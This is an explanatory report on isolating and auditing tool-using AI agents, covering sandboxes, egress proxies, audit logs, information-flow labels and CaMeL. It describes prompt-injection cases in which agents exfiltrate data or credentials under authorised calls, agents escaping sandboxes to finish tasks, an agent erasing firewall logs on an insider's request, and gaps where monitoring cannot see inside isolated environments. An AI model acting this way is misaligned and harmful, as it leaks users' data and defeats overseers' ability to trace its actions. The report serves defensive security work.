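# Isolating and auditing the consequences of AI agents that have tools, persistent state and external channels

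## Why an agent's consequences are hard to separate and trace

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool and reading the result before choosing again. Agents now fix bugs in software projects, operate websites and desktop applications, and automate parts of companies' IT operations. Because these actions change things outside the conversation, the people who deploy agents need to limit what an agent can reach and change (isolation) and to establish afterwards what it did (auditing).

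Computer security has dealt with isolation and auditing since the 1970s. Agents make both harder because nobody writes down their steps in advance, and because they read text from strangers while they have access to company systems. When something goes wrong, an investigator has to work out which of many changes the agent made and why.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into action. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers also call this software the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses that word for all the code that runs between model calls.

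The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request, such as a database query with certain arguments. The harness runs the query, formats the result and adds it to the prompt for the next call. When the history grows too long, the harness condenses it. The harness may also write notes to a memory file that later runs will read.

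A tool can be a search engine, a command line, a mail account or another company's web service. Many tools require a credential, such as a password or access token, which the harness can attach to the call without showing it to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A growing share of those tools act on systems rather than only read from them.

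An *effect* is a change that an agent's action makes outside the model, such as a new file, a sent message or a payment. NIST uses a narrower definition that counts only persistent changes outside the whole agent system. This excludes a note in the agent's own memory, even though the note may alter what the agent does later, so the broader definition is more useful to an investigator. A *consequence* is an effect together with what follows from it, including through other agents and people. For example, if an agent sends an email and a customer closes an account after reading it, the effect is the sent email, and the consequence also includes the account closure.

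A *channel* is any path by which information or effects pass between an agent and something else, whether or not anyone intended it. *Persistent state* is anything that outlasts a session and can affect a later one, such as memory files, workspaces, caches, databases and scheduled jobs. A *principal* is a person, organisation or agent in whose name an action has authority, or to whom an investigator can attribute the action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and "thus the unit of accountability".

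### An email that disclosed too much

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case that shows most of the difficulties. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company wants to know what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

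To answer the first question, the company needs the records the query returned and the text that was sent outside the company. Whether the email was allowed depends on the rule in force at the time and on any approval a person gave. Responsibility depends on who asked for the email, which component picked out the sensitive detail, and who set the agent up in a way that allowed this. Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed systems cannot answer these questions with confidence. Their evidence that the problem is so common is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which they treat as a proxy for missing audit evidence, and they examined no commercial deployments.

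They also distinguish three terms that people often use loosely. *Accountability* is the goal that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. *Auditability* is a property of a system that keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make that judgement. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing and judging the behaviour from that evidence. In the email case, the investigator does the auditing next week, but the company's engineers determined the system's auditability months earlier, when they decided what the harness would record. The investigator cannot add a field that nobody captured. Auditability has five conditions, ranging from a usable record of each action to protection of that record against tampering.

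Other sources define these terms slightly differently. The security text *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines auditing as both "Recording who did what to whom" and later examining the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and after it. It is useful to distinguish auditing from auditability because a company can audit a system diligently and still be unable to determine what happened if the system's auditability is poor.

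*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that logs and explanations are not enough for accountability unless they connect to people with actual duties and the power to intervene. It adds that the logging that makes an agent traceable can amount to surveillance. In the email case, a full record would contain a second copy of the customer data that the email disclosed.

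### A harmful call can look like any other

Suppose the company starts with the log of its mail tool and finds an entry with a time, a recipient and a status of "success". The entries for a hundred proper emails that week look the same, because the agent used its permissions to read customer records and send mail.

Outsiders can exploit this through prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that when such text leads an agent to send data out, the log contains a successful, authorised call and there is no signal after the fact. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies, gives a similar hypothetical case.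 An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Security engineers call the agent in such a case a *confused deputy*, a program whose authority is used by someone who lacks it.

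Surapani and colleagues explain why a permission check misses this. They distinguish between a map of authority, which records who delegated what to whom, and a map of information, which records the document, memory entry or tool result that each piece of content came from. The map of authority shows nothing wrong with the email. Only the map of information could show that a sentence in the outside service's reply led the agent to include an account history. Anthropic's pessimism is therefore justified for logs that list little more than calls. If a system also keeps what the agent read before each call, an investigator can compare that material with the call.

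A run is also hard to trace when the log omits what happened between the calls. In an extension of Nian and colleagues' example, the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, nobody can tell whether the first attempt succeeded or the agent evaded the rule on a retry.

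### Several actors can use one credential

The mail server's own log has an entry for the company's account, which identifies the credential used but not reliably who acted. Surapani and colleagues point out that a single call can involve four separate parties: one requests the task, another chooses the action, a third holds the credential and a fourth receives the call. In the email case, these are the employee, the agent, the harness and the mail server. If a second agent and a human assistant also send mail from the same account, the server records all three alike.

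Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals may use. When those individuals are people, a company can often find out who acted by asking them, but when they are copies of an agent running at once, there may be nobody to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about secret keys shared across agents and recommends that developers make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

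Separate keys establish which agent sent the email, but not on whose behalf it acted. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from user to agent to skill (a packaged set of instructions or code that an agent can load), then to a tool and a service. In one of their examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log contains B's call, but not A's request or the fact that the system selected the skill at runtime, so an investigator can see that B made the call but can't reconstruct the chain behind it. Different companies may run different links of that chain, and Jenkins and colleagues note that another party may control the logs the investigator needs.

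### The cause may lie in something stored days earlier

Suppose that on Monday the agent handles a support request and writes in its memory file that a partner may receive full account histories. On Thursday it reads the note and emails those histories to the partner. Thursday's *trace*, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results, contains no identifiable mistake, because the agent followed what looked like a standing instruction. To find the cause, an investigator must know that the note was in the file on Thursday, when it was added and what the agent was reading when it wrote the note. The file may also have changed since Thursday.

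According to Anthropic, a planted instruction can persist in product memory, project instruction files, workspaces and the working directories of scheduled agents. The agent then reloads it at every start. Stored material can also affect the wrong task without an attacker. Nian and colleagues, citing Yang and colleagues, describe agents that serve several users through shared state and accidentally apply material meant for one user to another.

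If Thursday's task is run again and produces a harmless email, the note may still have caused the problem the first time. The Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical, because the model's output is partly random and because the surrounding context has changed.

### The confinement problem

Keeping a program's activity separate from everything else is a classic problem in computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. Lampson noticed that customers can detect bad work from the wrong outputs, but that a leak generally leaves no sign. This is still true, and the company in the email case found out only because the recipient spoke up.

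Lampson listed ways the data might get out. The program could keep it until its owner next ran the program, write it to a file, send it in a message or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read a signal from the changes in speed. He sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which he defined as "those not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers also used the term for hidden uses of storage, and in that wider sense a covert channel is any path that carries information but was not meant to.

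Agents fit Lampson's conditions for confinement badly. A confined program must not keep memory between calls, but an agent often keeps persistent state by design. Under the simplest sufficient rule, total isolation, a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this quite impractical even then, and an agent could do little without tools. A looser rule permits calls, provided that any program the customer does not trust is also confined. The email agent queries an outside service that the company cannot confine, so the company must either trust that service or keep customer data out of the query.

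Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry as an easier alternative to closing it. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this limit may not contain the damage if the sender can pick out the fact whose disclosure would do the most harm.

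His problem is only about secrecy. An agent can delete a database or pay the wrong supplier without leaking anything, so isolating it also means restricting what it can change.

### Boundaries and records depend on each other

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent's code can reach. It helps an investigator by reducing the number of places where the agent could have had effects. Suppose the email agent's sandbox has three intended ways out: the customer database, the outside service and the mail server. An investigator checking whether customer data also went elsewhere has three sets of records to examine, though some doubt may remain about covert channels. If the agent had open access to the internet, a mail log with no sign of a leak would be only weak evidence that the data hadn't left by another route.

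The boundary narrows the search, but a record is needed to establish what crossed it. Software at the boundary can both restrict what crosses and record it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program from their own group that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. For every call, it stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis records the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation, so in the email case it would help more to establish what happened than who was responsible.

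Records also need protection from the agent. In another invented case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The guidance recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. Agents also sometimes get past boundaries. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, so logs stored inside the sandbox are weak evidence.

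Isolating an agent can also make it harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and still executes its code in one. When corporate security teams evaluated it, they found that this isolation prevented the monitoring software on their employees' computers from recording what happened inside the virtual machine. For now, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

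## Sandboxes: limiting where effects can occur

A sandbox limits what the code inside it can do to the computer it runs on. To open a file or send network traffic, a program must make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can reach. A flaw in that kernel may let code escape, so isolation is generally stronger when the code can reach less of it.

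### Process sandboxes

The lightest kind is a process sandbox, in which the operating system restricts one program and everything that program starts. The agent's code runs on the host's kernel, which blocks any request that breaks the rules, such as an attempt to write outside a permitted folder. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt, and Linux has several, including Landlock.

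NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why checking commands in the harness isn't enough. The harness can inspect a command before launching it, but it can't inspect the other programs that the command then starts. Rules in the kernel cover those programs too.

The shared kernel is also the weakness of this design. The documentation for gVisor, a stronger type of sandbox, describes the confined code as "only one system call away from host compromise". But a process sandbox adds very little overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux process sandbox that adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start. The short delay matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng still recommend a virtual machine for hostile code on computers that several customers share.

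Sandlock can also divert the agent's file changes into a separate layer, so that someone can inspect them before committing or discarding them. An auditor can then see which files the agent changed without searching the whole disk.

An auditor also has to confirm that the sandbox was running. GitLab's platform runs coding agents inside a process sandbox, but GitLab says that if a job cannot create the sandbox, the agent runs anyway and the job only logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, though GitLab cannot guarantee this for projects that supply their own container image.

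### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with a separate file system, list of processes and network settings. Code inside it cannot see the host's other files unless someone shares them with the container. However, all the containers on a machine use the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore exposes every one of them.

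Containers add more overhead than process sandboxes. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker, a container system, as in Sandlock. A database in Docker handled about 76% as many requests per second as it did without a sandbox.

A container usually starts from a prepared image, which an investigator can compare with the files at the end of the run to see what changed. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes a similar baseline called a manifest, which lists the files, code repositories and storage that a new workspace should contain. But if a run resumes an earlier session or starts from a saved snapshot, comparing its files with the manifest would attribute older changes to the latest run.

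### gVisor: a container with its own kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements the functions of Linux. When code in the container asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and replies without contacting the host.

When a request needs the host, the Sentry makes its own system calls from a small permitted set and never passes the original request through. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. gVisor does not stop attacks that extract data through the shared processor, and it does not restrict anything its configuration allows.

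How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Production guide* warns of slowdowns for databases and other programs that constantly use files or the network, while programs that mostly compute lose little speed. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and the overhead at 20 to 40% for sequential file reads. Since the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, users would hardly notice.

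gVisor lets an auditor observe the agent's code from outside the agent. *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains that every system call goes through gVisor's Sentry, and that operators can attach probes that report events inside the sandbox in real time. These events are captured below the level of the agent's own log, so they can include programs that the harness never recorded.

### Virtual machines

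A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program called the hypervisor manages that hardware and separates the virtual machine from the host. They share a physical processor and memory, but code inside the virtual machine cannot make system calls to the host's kernel. According to gVisor's documentation, virtual machines are the "gold standard" of isolation, but they reserve a lot of memory and take a long time to start a second kernel.

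Developers have reduced that overhead with microVMs, which are virtual machines with only the few parts a short job needs. Wang and Zheng list a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, Amazon's microVM, compared with 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. The strongest boundary is therefore not always the slowest to start. However, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents escaping from both containers and virtual machines.

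A virtual machine helps an auditor mainly because it can have very few ways out. Ghosh's Tracekit Box runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. Outgoing connections and file changes must pass through a handful of "doors" on the host, where a separate program decides on each request and signs a record of the decision. The agent works on a read-only copy of the project with a writable layer on top. When the job ends, the writable layer contains exactly what the job changed, and the system decides whether to copy each changed file into the real project.

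The record does not cover activity that stays inside the virtual machine. If the agent ran a program that read every file and wrote nothing, comparing the files would show no changes. The design also depends on the host and the person who operates it being trustworthy.

Many agents run without any of these protections. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited mainly through professional contacts and university forums and treats the result as anecdotal.

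### Three designs at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it chose a different sandbox for each of three products, based on what the agent needed to reach and how well its users could judge its actions.

The chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own temporary file system and no access to the user's files, which limits both how much damage the agent can do and how useful it is. The temporary file system makes tracing easier, because no earlier session could have left files there, but the evidence disappears with the session unless someone has copied it out.

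Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on a developer's own machine and needs access to the developer's files and command line. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention to them. Anthropic then added a process sandbox in which the agent could write to the project folder without asking but had no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

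Anthropic did not expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to be able to judge shell commands, so it relied on a virtual machine on the user's computer to limit the agent. In the first version, the agent could see a workspace folder that the user had chosen and a settings folder, but nothing else on the host, and the user's credentials stayed outside. Cowork can connect a folder in one of three modes:

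- read-only
- read-write
- read-write without deletion

If a folder was read-only, an investigator can rule out changes to it through that connection. The mode that prevents deletion offers less assurance, because an agent that can write to a file could presumably still replace its contents.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, because any failure there made the whole product unusable. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that in local sessions the agent now reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the computer, under permission checks in the application. Only shell commands and generated code run in the virtual machine. An investigator who looked only at the virtual machine would miss some of the agent's file changes. New sessions run by default on Anthropic's servers, each in a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session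 ends.

Anthropic reports that the established hypervisors and system-call filters in these products held up, and that the flaws were in the software it had written around them.

### Why an approval is weak evidence

The 93% figure gives a reason to doubt that a logged approval means a person authorised the command. It does not prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) makes the same point about a newer figure of 97%.

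A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what an approval is worth. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that reviewers approve every safe command. They also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Among approved commands, the share that is dangerous is then

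(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.87%.

The approval lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.87%. Late in a session, when reviewers block 5% of dangerous actions, it falls to 0.95%. Real users may be more careful with their own files than testers are, but an investigator would need separate evidence of that.

A user can approve a type of action once and let the agent repeat it without considering each later action individually. NVIDIA considers this kind of approval inadequate for actions that would otherwise break isolation. It helps if the log distinguishes these repeated actions from ones the user approved individually. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes events that record whether a user approved or rejected an action, or the agent started it automatically under existing permissions.

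Even a request from the user may not reflect what the user wanted. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, the agent sent credentials to an outside address. The employee had started the task without understanding what it would do.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and about 3% of individual permission requests. An approved plan is therefore better evidence of a person's intention, although someone still has to check that the agent followed it. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. A log of approvals alone would omit much of their supervision.

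### Sandboxes for individual tools

A sandbox around a whole agent applies the same rules to every task. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting limits for each tool call instead. It gives the example of a tool that is described as only writing text to a file, but also sends the text's length to a metrics service. This may be unacceptable if the text comes from a confidential project.

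In their method, an analysis program examines the tool's source code before the agent runs. It considers every way the code could execute and finds the operations that affect the outside world, such as file writes and network connections. It then produces a *synopsis*, a summary of which inputs can lead to which kinds of effect. For the example tool, the synopsis shows that the text can affect the file system and the network. Software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the rules for the current task and refuses the call if those rules forbid network access.

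The synopsis can show that a tool writes files but not which files, because the agent supplies the location only when it calls the tool. The tool's developer therefore wraps each of these operations in a small runtime check. The check receives the rules for that call and can block, for example, a write outside the project folder. The analysis program then examines the code again to verify that every operation has a check and that nothing in the tool can alter the rules before they reach it. A full system would also need proof that the tool's server is running the code the program analysed.

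Adam and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying recorded agent sessions in three scenarios. In one, the agent saved a secret key to a settings file. In another, it edited confidential code with a tool that secretly collected metrics. In the third, it published a project online. Each scenario had one version with only intended effects and another with an unwanted effect, such as publishing a secret key along with the project.

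| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and runtime checks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox got three of the six cases right, no more than with no protection. It blocked a legitimate change to a settings file because such changes are usually suspicious, and it let the secret key out because publishing code is usually fine. The combined method got all six right because its rules could change with each call.

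Six cases chosen by the system's designers provide little evidence of how it would perform in general use. Adam and colleagues also assumed that a reliable source would supply the correct rules for each task, which may be the hardest part. Their evaluation did not measure speed. The prototype works on tools written in Rust, a programming language whose strictness makes code easier to analyse. Many tools use Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would probably reject more legitimate calls. The analysis also cannot follow an effect into a database or another company's web service.

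If the analysis is sound and a tool's synopsis lists no network effects, an investigator can rule out that tool as the direct route of a leak without reconstructing every call.

### Isolation can block monitoring

Monitoring software called *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software could detect from the host that Claude Cowork's virtual machine was running, but could not inspect the programs inside it.

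The event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards did not help stop an action in progress. They also came from the product under investigation, whereas EDR software gives the company an independent view.

Anthropic has since reduced the delay. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's support pages, its audit logs still did not cover Cowork, and neither did its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. By November, the API covered Cowork, and companies could receive events in real time. Each event carries an identifier that links it to the user's prompt, so an investigator can reconstruct which tool calls followed from a request.

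By default, these events leave out the text of prompts and the inputs to tools, so a company might learn that the agent ran a command successfully but not what the command was. Administrators can turn on fuller recording for some sessions, but this means storing more sensitive data. EDR software still cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and sessions on Anthropic's servers do not run on the company's computers.

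A log of tool calls is also less detailed than a record from the operating system. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports the security company Sysdig's finding that the kernel registers about seven processes for each action an agent logs. Sysdig sells kernel-level monitoring, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but such a gap would be expected from NVIDIA's account of hidden subprocesses.

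Developers can avoid part of the conflict by building monitoring into the boundary. OpenAI recommends keeping the harness and the audit logs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot reach them. Airlock, a prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft, runs the agent in one virtual machine and a supervisor in another, and the processor's hardware protects each from the other and from the host. The supervisor checks and logs all the agent's file and network operations. The log would survive even if the agent took full control of its own virtual machine.

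Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much Airlock slowed a development board. File-system performance and latency for small network messages worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. They expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The supervisor still cannot provide a complete trace of what the agent computed inside its own virtual machine, so Airlock is better at protecting the log than at restoring the visibility that EDR software would have had.

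### Effects through permitted outside tools

A sandbox controls only the code that runs inside it. When the email agent from the earlier example asks the mail server to send a message, the server sends it from a computer outside the sandbox. If the rules allow the agent to contact the server, the request goes through whether the email is routine or discloses a customer's history. Ghosh acknowledges the same limit in Tracekit Box, which restricts the hosts an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

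Comparing files before and after a run does not reveal these effects either. An operator who uses Sandlock can discard every file that an agent changed, but cannot recall a network request that has already gone out. OpenAI's snapshots skip remote storage that a developer has connected to the workspace, so they would not contain an agent's edit to a document there.

Controlling how an agent uses a permitted tool requires software that examines its calls. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an example from Amazon that combines a process sandbox with rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions. Several checkpoints write to one shared history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer file, or limit payments to $100 a day. The history omits reads and writes to files that the user has granted the agent directly. For a $50 payment, it would show that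 the agent had made the request and that the rules allowed it, but an investigator would need the payment service's records to confirm that the money had moved.

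## Channel restriction: controlling and labelling what crosses the boundary

The email agent's operators can limit which destinations it may contact from its sandbox. They can also track the information itself and decide where each piece may go. Limiting destinations is simpler.

### How an egress proxy works

*Egress* is traffic that leaves the sandbox for other systems. An *egress proxy* is a program that all this traffic has to pass through. When code in the sandbox tries to contact a website, this happens:

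1. The sandbox offers no direct route to the internet, so the request goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy reads the destination, usually a domain name.
3. It looks for that domain on an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations.
4. If the domain is on the list, the proxy forwards the request and passes back the reply. Otherwise it refuses.
5. It records the time, the destination and the decision.

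According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox notifies the user immediately when it blocks a request, and the user can refuse it, allow it once or permit the destination permanently. Permanent permission changes the boundary for later sessions, so an investigator needs the allowlist as it stood during the run, which may differ from the current one.

An auditor can use the proxy's log to rule out direct contact with any site missing from it, but can learn much less from it about what the agent sent to a permitted site. Claude Code's network filter restricts which domains the agent can reach but does not otherwise inspect the traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy of this kind can usually record the site's name and the amount of data, but not the content.

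### An allowlist entry permits everything at that address

An allowlist entry for a domain permits every function the site offers. A site where an agent reads documentation may also accept file uploads and public comments.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because of a flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork. The product's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use its models, because Cowork cannot function without it. Files from a user's workspace left through this approved domain and ended up in another party's account. The proxy had checked the destination and correctly found it on the list.

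To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other program. The check now covers a request's account as well as its destination.

An auditor with only the original proxy's log would have seen a routine connection to Anthropic. The log listed domains but not the account that received the files, which was the detail the auditor needed. A proxy can record the account and the type of operation, but someone has to build that feature for each service.

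*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent under an attacker's influence can send out sensitive data in a plausible email. Operators therefore have to control the content and recipient of each email, as well as the account the agent uses.

Limiting where an agent can send data still stops many leaks. In Anthropic's internal exercise with stolen credentials, the malicious request came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment work in cases like this, such as an egress control that blocks the transfer whatever the user intended.

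### Incoming text can carry instructions

Prompt injections arrive through channels such as web pages, tool results and messages. Vetting a tool does not make the data it fetches safe. In Anthropic's example, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub passes a malware check and then loads a project description containing an attacker's text. A remote tool can also change its behaviour after a company has approved it.

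Anthropic routes tool calls through proxies, where a small, fast model can inspect the results before the agent reads them. No such defence catches everything. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

A successful attack leaves only an authorised call in the log, so an auditor can't find it by searching for errors or refused permissions. The system has to save each page and tool result as the agent received it, because a page's owner can change the page before anyone fetches it again.

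This evidence needs careful handling. After the credentials exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in an internal Slack channel, and someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker string to the thread to help them detect whether an agent picked it up. Similarly, if an auditor uses an agent to search stored tool results, that agent could pick up a working prompt from them.

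### Labels for source and permitted readers

*Information-flow control* tracks where each piece of information came from and who may read it, so it doesn't need an inspector to judge whether a text looks malicious. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) adapt this 1970s idea to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

Every value, such as a database field or a tool result, carries a label with two parts. The *integrity* part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the value. The *confidentiality* part can be either a public/secret marker or the set of people who may read the value.

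When the agent derives a value z from two others, x and y, the system combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the set of readers allowed by both labels. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read x, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read y, only Bob and Carla may read something derived from both.

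A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, and the system can't tell precisely which parts the model used. By default, the output therefore gets the combined label of everything the model has read so far.

The system checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the call may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
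- **Permitted flow:** data with the set of permitted readers S may go to a set of recipients R only if every member of R is also in S.

A company can require an action to satisfy both rules or only one of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the trusted-action rule to consequential actions but allows a tool call that sends data out if it satisfies either rule. This lets a user deliberately share something confidential, provided that no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

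### The email example with labels

Suppose that the recipient in the email case works for a partner company, which may see the status of an order but not the customer's account history. The company could label the agent's inputs like this:

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Order status | Trusted | Employee, support team, partner |
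| Account history | Trusted | Employee, support team |
| Outside service's reply | Untrusted | Anyone |

The agent reads all four and writes a draft. The outside service's reply makes the draft untrusted, and the account history limits its readers to the employee and the support team. When the agent tries to send the draft to the partner, the call fails both rules, so the system blocks it or asks a person.

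If the agent never retrieves the account history, the partner is permitted to read everything in the draft, so the call satisfies the permitted-flow rule. Labels do not establish whether a text is true, so the outside service's reply could still have made the email misleading.

Now suppose the agent reads the history but never contacts the outside service, and includes the history in the email by mistake. Because everything it read is trusted, a policy that accepts either rule lets the email through, and the company has the same disclosure as before without any attacker. A policy that requires both rules would block it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that checks designed to stop attacks do not protect against a model's own misunderstandings.

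Labels also block harmless emails. If the agent reads all four values and leaves the history out of its draft, the draft still gets the restrictive label. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping some of the data out of the planning model's context.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a 2023 pattern by the software developer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder.

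A *privileged* model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program and controls all tool calls. Text in the email can't add a step, because the model that chose the steps never reads it.

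An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, and Willison's original pattern had no defence against this. In CaMeL, each value carries tags, called *capabilities*, that record its sources and permitted readers. The address inherits the email's tags. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks whether the recipient is trusted. If not, the system can ask the user. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as small Python functions that examine the tool, its arguments and their tags, then return a decision with a reason. Willison considers writing and maintaining these policies a serious burden.

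Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. "Comparable" may be generous, since Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for CaMeL and similar systems at up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, and a loss of 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

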